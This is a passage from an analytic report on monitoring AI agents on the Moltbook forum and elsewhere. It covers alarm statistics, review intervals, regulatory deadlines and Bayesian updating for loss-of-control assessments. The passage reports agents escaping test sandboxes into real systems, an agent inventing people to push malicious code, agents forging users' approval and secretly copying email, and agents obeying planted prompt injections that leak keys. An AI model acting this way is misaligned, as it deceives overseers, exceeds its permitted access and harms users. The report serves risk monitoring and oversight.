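The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in the 1950s for inspecting factory output, and public health agencies now use it and related methods to look for outbreaks in counts of reported illness. Epidemiologists have to allow for weekends and holidays, when fewer people see a doctor, and for late reports, which make the latest days look quieter than they were. Counts of agent incidents probably need similar corrections, since people may use agents less at weekends and may post about a failure months after it happened.

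Real incidents also tend to cluster. One faulty skill file can cause ten failures in a day, and a widely shared story can prompt many people to post about their own agents. This makes false alarms more frequent than in the table, so a programme should test its threshold on past counts before relying on it.

Growth in the use of agents can also set off the alarm, even if no agent becomes more likely to misbehave. If use doubles every four months and behaviour stays the same, an average of 2 incidents a day will pass 3 after about ten weeks. From then on S will tend to rise, and the alarm will eventually sound. If companies publish the number of sessions, the programme can scale λ0 and λ1 to it. Otherwise, the programme could update the normal rate every month from recent counts, but then a slow increase in misbehaviour would become part of the normal rate and might never cause an alarm. To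 guard against this, it could keep a second total that uses the original rate.

### When the population changes between reviews

A fixed schedule suits an ecosystem that changes at a fairly steady pace, but Moltbook changed abruptly in February. Li's timing test classed 9.2 per cent of accounts as autonomous between 30 January and 2 February, 47.9 per cent over the next four days, after the outage, and 39.3 per cent between 7 and 10 February. The test is too unreliable for the exact figures to mean much. But only agents whose owners had reconnected them were active after the outage, so earlier measurements might no longer have applied.

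A programme that issued an assessment on 1 February and planned the next for 1 March would have missed several changes besides the outage. On 5 February four accounts published 118,199 comments, compared with 256 in all the days before. On the same day Moltbook began to recommend more frequent visits, so an agent that followed the new instructions could read planted text eight times as often. After 10 February Moltbook restricted its API. A one-day sample each week would have had a one-in-seven chance of including the comments from 5 February.

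The set of active agents also changed. Li had classified 629 accounts as autonomous in the original data, and 474 of them (75.4 per cent) posted nothing during the extra days added for the paper's second version. Li suggests that many were abandoned experiments. The extension lasted only about four days, so some may have returned later. But the typical autonomous account had been posting 11 times a day, so four days of silence would be unusual. Some owners may not have reconnected their agents after the key reset.

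About two-thirds of the accounts in the study, 37,130 in all, first posted after the original period. Li estimates that these new accounts raised the autonomous share by 4.6 percentage points, while the longer record lowered it by 4.7 points because some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be. An analyst who followed only the overall share would have seen almost no change, even though most of the accounts were new.

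This turnover limits how long a measurement of uptake stays useful. Suppose a programme finds that 2 per cent of active agents obey a planted request, and a week later three-quarters of the agents it tested are no longer active. The result then describes the current population only if the newcomers run similar models with similar instructions. Only hundreds of Moltbook accounts have stayed active for three months or more, so a quarterly assessment would cover an almost entirely new group each time. The programme should report what share of the agents in its last assessment are still active, and repeat its uptake test when that share falls below, say, half.

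### Event triggers

A programme can deal with abrupt changes by listing in advance the events that require an early review.

| Event | What might change | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents move to a new model | How often agents obey planted instructions | Uptake tests on the new model |
| A new market for tools or skills opens | What agents can do, and where attackers can put malicious files | Payment tools, and the most downloaded new skills |
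| A platform changes its owner or rules | Who may join, how often agents visit, what outsiders can collect | Instruction files, API access, verification |
| An outage or key reset occurs | Which agents are active | Turnover, and breaks in every series of counts |

The first row matters because Liu and colleagues found large differences in uptake between models. If most agents switched from a strong model to a weak one, the risk could change greatly in a week even if what people posted stayed the same.

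The programme needs to limit the work that triggers create. Model releases alone might set one off every few weeks, and a team that wrote a full assessment each time would do little else. The team could start with a one- or two-hour check, and reissue the assessment only if the check showed that one of its main assumptions no longer held.

Some effects take time to appear. The sharpest change in Exame's sample began nearly three months after Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook, so a review in March would probably have found little. Any event that triggers a review should therefore be followed by further reviews, perhaps a month and then three months later.

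Scheduled reviews are needed even when there are triggers, because triggers work only for events that somebody expected and noticed. A slow drift in how owners configure their agents, for instance, includes no single event that would trigger a review. For a forum like Moltbook in its first weeks, a reasonable plan would be to collect posts every three minutes, check alerts every five hours, run CUSUM every day, and reissue the assessment after ten weeks or when a check shows that it has failed, whichever comes first.

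### Intervals in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The general limit is 15 days, according to *Article 73*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated web copy of the provision. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which makes the short deadlines more practical.

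It is unclear whether these deadlines bind anyone yet. The Future of Life Institute and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* both give 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But in July the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, but doesn't mention incident reports. Many agents would fall outside the rule anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

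The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and its text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's control. After the first report, companies must send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

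All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's involvement, so they don't limit how long the company can take to notice. If an agent leaks files for three months before anyone notices, the company can still report on time.

The code requires companies to update their risk assessments both on a schedule and in response to events. A company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. The company must update the report early if it has good reason to think its safety case has been seriously weakened. Possible reasons include new tools, new uses, and serious incidents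 or near misses with a similar model. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Each company must also review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if signs suggest it is failing. The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing this part of the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A quantity that doubled every four months would grow 64-fold in two years.

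Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, requires a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report can be up to 30 days out of date when published. The data could therefore be seven months old before the next report replaces them, and in that time a quantity that doubles every four months would have grown 3.4-fold. The policy also requires an extra analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

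| Requirement | Regular interval | Growth over that interval, if doubling takes four months | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, model report | 6 months | 2.8-fold | New tools or uses, serious incidents, changes to the model |
| EU code, framework review | 12 months | 8-fold | Signs that the framework is failing |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | 1.7- to 2.8-fold | A separate analysis of a more capable or riskier model |

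A shorter interval between tests isn't always better, because a hurried test can miss what a model is able to do. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But a company that tests its own models also saves money by testing less often, and a three-day delay is a weak argument for adding three months. Anthropic could have kept a brief quarterly check and done the full tests twice a year.

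All these documents concern single models, systems or companies, and none requires anyone to assess a population of agents with different owners. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that periodic reports work badly even for a single agent. A report may be accurate when a company sends it, but an agent's risks depend on where people use it and what tools they give it, and both can change the next day. They want regulators to have "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice. They also suggest that the AI Office, or another central body, pool the information that companies already provide under the Act, because no single company can see how agents from several companies interact.

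The code's event triggers address part of this criticism, since a company that gives its model a new tool has to reconsider the risks. They work less well when an outsider publishes a skill file that thousands of agents install, because the model's developer may not hear of it. The code lists public forums and social media among the places a company might monitor after release, so a developer could choose to follow Moltbook, but it doesn't have to.

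Continuous data would shorten only the collection interval. Someone would still have to review it, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves doubt that the AI Office has enough people. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. If it received a live feed but reviewed it once a quarter, it could take three months to notice a problem. The office would probably benefit more from a feed from a few large platforms, with a daily CUSUM and two or three people to check its alarms, than from a comprehensive feed that nobody had time to read.

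## Changing the assessment when the evidence changes

Simula rated Moltbook "critical" three days after the site opened. Most of what researchers know about the site came later, and it weakens some of the original concerns while confirming others. An ongoing monitoring programme needs a rule for how much to change its assessment in response to each new piece of evidence.

### Updating the odds

The programme can use the same arithmetic as for comparing indicators:

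new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a programme estimates a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that thieves are taking keys from agents on a forum. An owner then provides a log in which an agent sends its key to a stranger's address. If such a log is six times as likely when thieves are at work as when they are not, the odds rise to 6 to 4, or a 60 per cent chance.

A sceptic who started at 1 per cent would move only to about 6 per cent after seeing the same log. Two assessors can agree about the evidence and still publish different estimates, so they should publish their starting estimates too.

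Evidence can also turn out to be unreliable. If the owner later admits that she staged the transfer as a test, the programme can divide the odds by 6 to return to 20 per cent, but only if somebody wrote down that factor.

### Reports that share a source

The most common error in this arithmetic is to multiply the ratios of several reports that come from one source. Suppose the programme starts with a probability of 10 per cent that agents have formed a secret group, and three news outlets then report that they have. Each report would have a ratio of 5 on its own. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125 and raises the probability to 93 per cent. But if two of the outlets copied the first, the combined ratio is only 5 and the probability should rise to 36 per cent.

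For each further report, the analyst should ask how much it adds once the first is known:

joint ratio = ratio of the first report × ratio of the second, given the first

An outlet that copies a story would do so whether or not the story is true, so its ratio is 1. An outlet that examined the agents' logs itself might have a ratio of 3, which would bring the probability to 63 per cent.

Li writes that the most viral Moltbook screenshots led back to marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist, and Live Science makes a similar point. Both rely on Harlan Stewart, so they count as one finding. The same applies to reports of the Observatory's July count. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* credits The Guardian, which got the figures from the Observatory.

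Studies can also depend on one another without copying. Manik and Wang took their posts from Simula's archive, so a gap in the archive would distort both their results and Simula's.

### Separate claims and a dated log

"Moltbook is dangerous" is too broad a claim to update, because a discovery may make one danger less likely and leave another unchanged. The programme has to split the assessment into claims narrow enough that two people would agree on what would make each one true.

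US agencies made one such distinction on 16 October 2026, in voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that breaches an operator's limits. They treat anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. The definition would therefore cover an agent that starts asking for keys unprompted, but not one that obeys a thief's post. Evidence that agents obey such posts is not evidence that they will ask for keys unprompted.

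An entry in the programme's log might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least ten owners a month lose keys because their agents obey text on the forum |
| Probability | 30% |
| Confidence | Low, because no owner has shared logs |
| What would raise it | A high rate of uptake in next month's test (to 60%) |
| What would lower it | A low rate in the same test (to 20%) |
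| Version | 2, dated 14 February; version 1 gave 20% |
| Reason for the change | Thieves' posts now reach the popular list, where more agents read them |

Confidence is a separate entry because an estimate of 30 per cent can come from a good survey or from almost no information. New evidence should usually move the estimate much further in the second case.

If the programme thinks a high result has a 25 per cent chance, the average of the two possible new values in the table, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the old value: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. An assessor who expects both results to raise the probability has made a mistake, and writing the values down before the test exposes it. Li made a version of this mistake with the timing test by counting both agreement with other measures and the lack of it in the test's favour.

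Dated versions also protect analysts from unfair criticism. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* describes how hindsight bias leads critics who already know the outcome of a case to exaggerate how well they would have judged it. A log shows what information the analysts had at the time. It also prevents analysts from misremembering their earlier judgments as more accurate than they were.

### Heuer's matrix and Grabo's warnings

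Intelligence services have long had methods for this kind of judgement. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is about analysts who settle on a likely explanation and stop once they find plenty of evidence that fits it, overlooking that most of that evidence also fits other explanations.

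Heuer's remedy has eight steps. The analysts list the possible hypotheses, list the evidence, and put both into a matrix. They discard evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, then try to disprove each hypothesis instead of confirming a favourite. They check which few items the conclusion depends on, report how likely all the hypotheses are, and name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong. Here is a small matrix for the "No more humans" posts of 31 January:

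| Evidence | Agents acting on their own | One operator with a script | Many owners joking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile wording | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Thousands of near-identical posts | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| 4,999 posts in one minute from two accounts | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The hostile wording that made the posts famous does not help distinguish between the hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that someone is ill but not which illness they have.

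The matrix also shows a weakness of the method. The last two rows record largely the same fact, so an analyst who counts inconsistencies row by row will count it twice.

A more serious weakness is that counting inconsistencies leaves out base rates. Suppose 99 of every 100 odd-looking accounts are harmless, and a strange log entry is five times as probable for a dangerous account as for a harmless one. In the matrix, the entry counts against "harmless", so the method favours "dangerous", which has fewer marks against it. By the odds rule, the odds of danger are only 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 per cent. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are far from equal. Those probabilities are almost always far from equal in a programme that looks for rare threats.

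Tests of the method have been discouraging. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, intelligence analysts who used the matrix were less likely than other analysts to use relevant base rates. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports no evidence that the method improves probability judgements. The people who used it also gave weight to evidence that did not distinguish between the hypotheses, an error Heuer designed the matrix to correct.

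Heuer suggests fixing this by replacing the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true. If the team also gives each hypothesis a starting probability and avoids double-counting evidence in overlapping rows, using the matrix becomes ordinary odds updating. The matrix is still useful for getting a team to think of more explanations and for recording how they reached a conclusion.

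Cynthia Grabo's work deals with threats that build gradually. She was a senior researcher and writer for the US Watch Committee, which existed from 1950 to 1975. She saw warning fail in Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. According to the publisher's description of her book *Anticipating Surprise*, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued her handbook as a classified document in 1972. The public book is a condensed version of her training manual and covers the steps of the warning process and how to judge what the collected information means.

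Lessons from failures are limited because studying the weeks before an invasion shows which signs came first, but not how often the same signs appeared without an invasion following. That frequency is needed for the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A hostile movement of agents has no past cases to study, so even the early signs can't be learned this way.

### Moltbook, claim by claim

Suppose an assessor reads the manifestos on 31 January and gives a 20 per cent probability to the claim that agents on Moltbook are organising against people without human direction. The percentages in this example are illustrative, but the evidence is real.

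| Evidence | Probability if the movement is real | Probability if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts produced most of the "No more humans" flood | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| The best-known screenshots led to marketers or missing posts | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |
| Zenity found no large-scale autonomous collaboration | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| Anti-human posts became rarer after the outage | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |
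| Other researchers report coordinated swarms that take keys | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The last row supports the claim and comes from *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a dataset paper that lists threats other researchers have reported on the site. The row's ratio is only 2 because one person with many accounts could produce the same pattern. The five ratios multiply to 1/18, which changes odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 72, a probability of 1.4 per cent.

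The probability of the claim still falls sharply, though not to zero, under different assumptions. The flood and the later decline may partly be the same evidence, since posts become rarer when a script stops, and leaving out the decline gives 2.7 per cent. Heuer warns that finding no evidence of deception does not disprove it, because a competent deceiver leaves little. If hostile agents would hide well, Zenity's finding deserves a ratio of about 0.9 instead of 1/3, which gives 3.6 per cent. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at about 5.

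The assessor should revise the number in the second claim, that 1.5 million dormant agents form an army awaiting instructions. The harm to people depends more on the number of owners than on the number of registered accounts, because a hundred agents with access to one inbox can expose only that inbox. Wiz traced the accounts to about 17,000 owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found about 107,000 linked X accounts, which probably overstates the number of owners, since one person can hold several X accounts.

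If half of the owners still have an agent running, a fifth of those agents read a particular post, and 5 per cent of the readers obey it, the post would affect 85 owners by Wiz's count and about 535 by the other count. These assumptions are guesses, and a post that stayed on the popular list for weeks would reach more agents. But both results are far below 1.5 million, even though the calculation includes agents that read and never post, the "silent majority" that worried Riegler and Gautam.

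The third claim is that agents on Moltbook are exposed to malicious instructions. In January, the 506 injection posts that Simula found might have justified 95 per cent confidence in this claim. Since then, 10a Labs has found malicious posts in ordinary discussions, and Zenity has shown that agents fetch the newest and most popular posts. A combined likelihood ratio of 5 for these two findings raises the odds from 19:1 to 95:1, or 99 per cent. The discovery that humans wrote many of the worst posts does not lower this figure.

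| Claim | 31 January | 1 June | Confidence in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are organising against people on their own | 20% | 1 to 4% | Moderate |
| One planted post could activate a very large number of agents | Up to 1.5 million accounts | Perhaps 85 to 535 owners | Low |
| Agents are exposed to malicious instructions | 95% | 99% | High |
| Owners are losing keys or files as a result | 50% | 50% | Low |

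The assessment in the last row is unchanged because the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that their weakest model followed the instructions on 16 of 30 planted web pages and their strongest on only one, and nobody knows which models Moltbook's active agents use.

A single overall rating would hide nearly all of this. If the programme publishes its highest rating, the result will still be "critical" in June, as it was in January, because exposure has not improved, and readers will think nobody has learned anything. If it averages its ratings, the result might drop to "medium", and Moltbook's staff might relax their filters just when the case for the filters has become stronger.

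### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August, new evidence strengthened other claims. OpenAI models taking a cyber skills test broke out of an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's production database. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet. These runs made up three incidents, each involving unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts had described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

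On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in its own tests had acted against real projects and people. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500, while the institute reported that its agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* is right that the institute's figures are not a failure rate for products on sale.

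On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed these incidents at Level 2 of its "Loss of Control Risk Schema". This is the same scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, that its February report used for warning levels under almost the same title. In February Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied. The August article rates a group of incidents rather than the world as a whole, but it is the closest IST has come to giving a current level.

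IST gives two reasons for Level 2: the behaviour had moved from testing into production, and the incidents converged on one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. Both reasons can be challenged, from opposite directions.

Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that none of the incidents occurred in ordinary commercial deployment. All began in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. If "production" refers to where the agent is being used, the incidents fit Level 1, which covers controlled evaluations. IST evidently applies the term to the systems the agents reached, which included Hugging Face's production database.

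The published conditions also support a higher rating. One sign of Level 3 is two or more indicators in the same system or context. IST itself identifies two indicators in the Hugging Face case (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation) and three in the worst British case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). The article does not explain why that condition did not apply.

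Other scales give different results. An AI-generated label in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies OpenAI's containment failures as a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines three degrees of loss of control. The summer's events probably belong to the mildest, "deviation", which covers harm too small or brief to count as a national event.

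Assessing each claim separately avoids much of this argument. The evidence now establishes that a leading model with internet access and weak safeguards can attack outsiders without instructions. The claim that people cannot stop such a model has gained little support, since people contained every case. The claim that agents in ordinary use will make such attacks within a year has more support than the second claim but less than the first. If a programme had given it a probability of 5 per cent, and judges the summer's events three times as probable if it is true as if it is false, the new probability is about 14 per cent.

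The three disclosures were not independent, so it would be wrong to treat them as such and arrive at a ratio of 27 and a probability of 59 per cent. IST notes that all the incidents involved some disabled safety filters, a path to the internet and a lack of real-time monitoring. Anthropic's review also followed OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that searches its records is likely to find something even if ordinary use has not become more dangerous.

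Later evidence is more directly relevant to ordinary use. On 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by Claude, including working around restrictions to reach gated data. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, several of the cases occurred during regular use of agents and had minimal impact. A likelihood ratio of 2 for Anthropic's report would raise the estimate from 14 to 24 per cent.

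### Would the Observatory's counts justify Level 3?

The Loss of Control Observatory's reports come mainly from people using agents for ordinary tasks, so Mondaq's objection does not apply to them. The cases include systems that imitated their users' writing style to approve their own actions, according to Știrile ProTV. Level 3's first condition is multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments, which seems easy to meet with about 300 incidents in July.

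The count is still poor evidence for it. Most of the Observatory's winter cases had the lowest qualifying score, and its definition includes open disobedience as well as scheming. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports 30 incidents since 2022 in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, compared with the Observatory's 1,664 in less than a year. The totals differ far too much for anyone to infer from either one how common incidents are.

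However, the first condition doesn't require a high count. A dozen authenticated transcripts from different owners and models, all showing an agent that forged its user's approval, would satisfy it better than 300 unchecked screenshots. If the Observatory checked a sample and found a dozen transcripts like these, Level 3 would be the correct level under IST's text. It would probably have been correct in March too, when the count was about as high.

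Another sign of Level 3 is that anomalies become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated. The July rise doesn't show whether anomalies became more frequent per session, because nobody publishes how much people use agents. Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, repeats the claim that serious cases are a growing share of the total. That would be useful evidence, but the article gives no numbers.

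Nothing here supports Level 4 by Verma's test of reversibility, because people contained the incidents.

IST does not appear to have published a later rating, although new evidence has emerged. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran them. A short, dated note saying that the rating remained at Level 2 because no email had been copied would have shown readers that IST had reviewed the incident.

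### Updates between editions

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, has a practical way to publish such notes. Its first edition came out in January 2025, but by autumn its writers had concluded that the field was moving too fast for an annual report, as they explain in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a novelty in January and in everyday use by October.

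The International AI Safety Report therefore introduced short Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on 15 October. It covers capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February. It summarises changes since the previous edition, and each section lists its own updates and evidence gaps.

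Each Key Update revises only part of the report. A subject that neither update covered kept its January 2025 text for 13 months, and readers could not tell whether the writers had rechecked it. A watch programme that borrows the format should end every update with a list of the claims it did not review and the date each was last reviewed. The report also avoids specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) notes. That probably makes quick revisions easier to agree on, since more than 30 countries and international organisations back the report.

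### Raising quickly and lowering slowly

Many people who work on warning would rather raise a rating too early than too late. Mariami Tkeshelashvili argues in IST's Q&A that waiting for harm to appear can be too damaging. In their February report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that they act faster than people can respond.

That is a good argument for acting at a low probability, but not for raising the probability more readily than lowering it. Suppose evidence arrives in pairs, in which one item should double the odds and the next should halve them, leaving the odds unchanged. An assessor who gives the reassuring items half their proper weight multiplies the odds by about 0.71 each time instead of 0.5. After ten pairs, the odds have grown 32-fold, and a claim that began at 10 per cent has risen to 78 per cent.

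The programme can build the caution into its published rating instead. It might raise the rating as soon as the probability passes 20 per cent and lower it only after 60 days below 10 per cent. The rating then does not switch back and forth with every new report, and the probability beside it remains the programme's best estimate.

Early warnings can reduce the number of people who act on a real threat, because false alarms make people stop listening. Suppose 1,000 owners follow a programme's warnings, and each false one causes a tenth of those still listening to stop. A cautious programme issues ten warnings, one of which is real and equally likely to come at any point. On average, about 650 owners will act on the real one. A stricter programme issues only three warnings but misses one real threat in five. Even allowing for the misses, an average of about 720 owners will act.

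If each false warning put off only a twentieth of the audience, the cautious programme would do better, by about 800 owners to 760. The choice therefore depends on how quickly people tire of warnings, which a programme can measure by counting how many owners replace their keys after each one. It also depends on the harm. An owner can replace a stolen key in minutes, so a warning about keys can wait for a second piece of evidence, but a warning about a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's control probably should not wait.

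Warning only the people at risk limits the harm from a false alarm. If a malicious skill file affects only agents that run on one model, owners who use other models don't need to be told.

The programme also needs to count its mistakes fairly. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the sorting of warnings into successes and failures. If owners replace their keys after a warning and no thefts follow, a simple tally would count the warning as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented the thefts. The log should therefore record what people did after each warning and whether the harm occurred.
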